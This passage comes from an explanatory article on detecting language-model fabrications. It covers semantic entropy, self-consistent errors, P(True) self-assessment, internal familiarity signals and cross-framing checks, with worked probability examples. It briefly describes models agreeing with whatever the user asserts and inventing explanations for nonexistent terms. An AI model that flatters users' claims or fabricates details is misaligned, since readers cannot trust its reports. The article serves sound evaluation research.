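A score of zero means that all the answers agree. If the model's output probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can replace $P(c \mid x)$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well.

Suppose a model gives ten answers about where Oasis first played. Eight name the Boardwalk in various wordings, and two name other clubs, one each. The semantic entropy is

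$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 2 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.64$$

If the model gives five different clubs twice each, the semantic entropy, which is calculated over meanings, is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. Ordinary entropy, calculated over exact wordings, would count "the Boardwalk" and "it was at the Boardwalk" as different answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models of up to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ordinary entropy averaged 0.691 and semantic entropy 0.790, so semantic entropy ranks about one pair in five wrongly. The models are old, but semantic entropy is still used, and *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes it in a comparison of detectors.

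Some errors come from how the software groups answers. When a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some samples and to 1 October 1998 in others, the software treated these as different answers and wrongly reported a fabrication. More seriously, a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all match the model's wrong main answer.

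A low temperature makes such agreement more common without making the answer more likely to be right. Suppose that a wrong one-word answer has a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples give the wrong answer 21% of the time. At 0.5, the setting in *Too Consistent to Detect*, all 15 are wrong 83% of the time.

Articles need an extra step, because two versions of a biography may mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other biography online, and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. Semantic entropy over these answers picked out false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

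*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores a claim by sorting 25 new responses to the original prompt into those that support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculating the entropy of the three groups. If none of the 25 responses mentions an invented prize, they all fall into the same group and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all 25 confirmed the prize. The share of responses that support the claim would distinguish the two cases.

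### Asking the model to judge a claim

Asking the model whether a claim is true takes less work. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) defines two measures. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being correct, and P(IK) is the probability it assigns to knowing the answer, without reference to any particular proposed answer.

Such a score is well calibrated if claims scored 0.7 are true about 70% of the time, and it discriminates well if true claims score higher than false ones. A model that gives every true claim 0.6 and every false one 0.55 discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* that the answer probabilities of three older models, including GPT-2, were poorly calibrated.

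P(True) averaged an AUROC of 0.698 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, well below semantic entropy, even though the model was given its other sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples. It improved with model size, so it may do better in current models. Encouragingly, the censored Qwen3-32B in Casademunt and colleagues' study recognized most of its clearly untruthful answers.

Models seem better at judging whether a subject exists. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B about 156 real, fictional and made-up things, averaging its answers over several wordings and system prompts. The model misjudged only five, including four of the roughly 50 made-up names (about 8%). Jung and Gonen found similar error rates, 8% and 11%, when they asked a Llama 3 model of the same size whether their invented entities and terms existed. When asked what the terms meant, the model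 fabricated explanations for 51% of them.

A user who wants an article on an obscure subject should therefore first ask, in a separate conversation, whether the subject exists. This check would have caught most of GPT-OSS-20B's fabrications in the table above, but few of Gemini 2.5 Pro's fabrications about entities if that model accepted the same names under both questions.

The wording of the question matters because a model may agree with whatever the user says. For *Phare*, Le Jeune and colleagues wrote templates that present the same statement with different degrees of confidence, from "I heard somewhere that" to "It's an absolute fact". A question meant to check a claim should not imply that the claim is true. It should also be asked in a new conversation, because in the one that produced the article, the model would be judging a statement it had just made.

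### Signs that a subject is familiar

Experimenters with access to a model's weights can look for signs of recognition before the model answers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many components, ideally each with one recognizable meaning. Some components responded to whether the model could recall facts about a named athlete or film.

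By adjusting these components, the researchers made a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't know when it would otherwise have refused. They found the components in a base model, and the same adjustments changed when the chat version refused. Post-training therefore seems to have built refusals on a signal that was already in the base model.

A model could recognize the name Oasis and still invent the venue of the band's first concert, because recognizing a name is different from knowing a particular fact about it. Signals about whole answers have a similar weakness. Cheang and colleagues found that internal measures did little better than chance on wrong answers that drew on a real association.

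A familiar subject need not be real either. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) includes statements about fictional cities and about words from invented languages such as Dothraki. These names may well have appeared in a model's training data, although claims about them are not facts about the real world. An internal sign of familiarity is most useful when it is missing, because its absence warns that the model may be inventing its answer.

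*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes newer classifiers that can estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal states, or check long texts for fabrications, without drawing many samples. This saves computation, but a classifier that predicts whether a model's answers would agree will still miss errors the model makes consistently.

### Agreement across framings

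Samples from the same prompt all share its assumptions. Changing the framing is a harder test of whether the model is recalling a detail, because one invented to suit an encyclopedia entry may not reappear in a timeline or in the answer to a direct question.

The value of this test depends on how often true and false claims recur. Suppose that half of the claims in an article are true, that a second framing brings back 80% of the true ones, and that it brings back 10% of the invented ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a recurring claim is true is

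$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{recurs}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.89$$

A claim that doesn't recur still has an 18% chance of being true, and discarding these claims would lose a fifth of the true ones. These chances also depend on what share of all the claims are true. If only 20% are, which is possible for a very obscure subject, a recurring claim has a 67% chance of being true.

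In Naser's study, references that a model gave in two or three out of three runs matched a real publication 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for references it gave in only one run. The resemblance to the invented example is a coincidence. Naser reran the same prompt instead of changing the framing.

That comparison probably also exaggerates how well repetition detects fabrication. About 58% of the references that Naser counted as fabricated were near matches to real publications, and 71 of the 75 near matches checked were real. Many "fabrications" were therefore real papers with garbled details. Since a model is unlikely to garble a title the same way twice, these would tend to appear only once.

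Small changes to a prompt are a weak version of the test. *HACK* (2025) reworded the text before each question and found that a model's certainty identified errors in much the same way as before. Such rewording may add little to plain resampling, whereas changing the genre or the direction of the question removes more of the original prompt's influence.

Agreement between different models can also help distinguish recalled titles from invented ones. In Naser's data, 16.5% of titles given by only one model matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. Agreement between related models is less independent evidence. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had 54% of their combined titles in common, while most pairs of models shared 15–25%.

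Dasu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Eleven of their 270 requests fooled all 17 models, and 33 fooled at least 16, mostly with plausible names for packages that don't exist. In Naser's experiment, the models had to produce the titles themselves, so two of them were unlikely to invent the same one. Dasu and colleagues put the false name in the prompt, so the models' agreement came from the request and was not independent evidence that the package existed.

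### Errors that recur

The calculation above assumed that invented claims seldom recur. Suppose instead that 30% of the false claims are shared errors, which recur as often as true ones do. These might be common misconceptions or a model's usual guess for a certain kind of question. If $s$ is the share of such errors among the false claims, and a claim recurs in all of $n$ further framings, then

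$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{recurs in all } n) = \frac{0.8^n}{0.8^n + s \times 0.8^n + (1-s) \times 0.1^n}$$

| Further framings | No shared errors | 30% of false claims are shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.77 |

If there were no shared errors, a claim that recurred across three further framings would almost certainly be true. Shared errors cap that probability at $1/(1+s)$, or about 0.77, however many framings the experimenter tries, because more framings remove the claims a model makes up afresh each time but not the errors it makes every time.

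A widely repeated falsehood passes these checks because it appeared in many training documents and the model learned it the same way it learns facts. The model is therefore recalling the falsehood rather than inventing it, so it recurs across samples, framings and models, and may come with every internal sign of recognition. Agreement is evidence that a model has settled on an answer, but the answer's accuracy depends on the text or habit that produced it. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not detect errors a model has learned from its training data.

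For example, a good model will give Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street however the question is framed, but this consistency doesn't show that he existed.

False documents can also weaken a model's judgment more generally. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on confident documents about things that don't exist, then compared the probability they gave to real things being real with the probability they gave to invented things being real. The gap fell from 0.938 to 0.620. The models remained about 95% confident that real things were real, so the gap shrank because they became more likely to accept invented ones. Self-assessment may therefore be least reliable in a model that has absorbed a lot of false text.

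### A procedure for checking a claim

An experimenter who wants to check that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk should write down the exact claim and what will count as a match before running anything. "A club in Manchester" should not count. For a date, the experimenter should also decide whether the year alone is enough. An experimenter who decides these things after reading the responses can too easily treat a near miss as confirmation, or check only the claims that happened to reappear.

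The next step is to collect responses in several framings, such as a direct question about the band's first concert, an encyclopedia entry on Oasis, a timeline of the band's early years, and an unfinished passage about its formation. Each response should come from a new conversation, or the model may copy what it said earlier. The prompts should not name the Boardwalk or give clues that leave only a few possible clubs, since a correct answer would then not show that the model recalled it. A reverse question, which names the club and asks for the band, should leave out Oasis instead.

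The same prompts should then be run with an invented Manchester band in place of Oasis, to show whether the Boardwalk is just the model's standard guess for a Manchester band. The test should also include real but obscure bands, to show whether the model declines to answer about any unfamiliar band.

Invented names need checking, because a plausible name may belong to a real person. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) had GPT-5.1 invent experts, such as a "Professor Eleanor Vance" of a nonexistent Zurich institute, then checked by hand and through Google Scholar that none was real. *HalluLens* (2025) creates nonexistent animals, plants and medicines, whose names are easy to check against a fixed reference list. Controls should also be about as believable as the real subjects. Dasu and colleagues' models fell for only 14% of misspelled package names, compared with 94% of the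 well-formed fictional names in one popular package registry.

The experimenter should count support, contradiction and omission separately. Suppose that eight of 20 responses name the Boardwalk. If the other 12 don't mention the first concert, the model is consistent whenever the subject comes up, but if they name different clubs, it is probably guessing. The claim recurs in 40% of responses either way. Omissions mostly reflect what a genre has room for, so a short timeline that leaves out the venue is not evidence against the Boardwalk.

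Only outside evidence can then separate a recalled fact from a recalled falsehood. The best sources did not get the claim from each other or from a language model, such as a contemporary concert listing and an interview with a band member. If a search finds nothing either way, the claim stays unverifiable, however often the model repeats it. Search is more decisive about whether a subject exists. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial assistants with web search often declined to describe invented things, probably because the search found nothing. They warn that a model may still fabricate when a search for a rare term returns some matches, because it learned too little about the term in training.

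An experimenter with many claims to check can verify a random sample by hand and measure how often the true and false ones recur. These rates can replace the 80% and 10% in the calculation, as long as they come from the same model and from subjects of similar obscurity. The rate for false claims has to come from real subjects, because a model may repeat misconceptions that people have spread about them. Invented subjects only show how often a model repeats its own guesses, so using them would make agreement look more trustworthy than it is.
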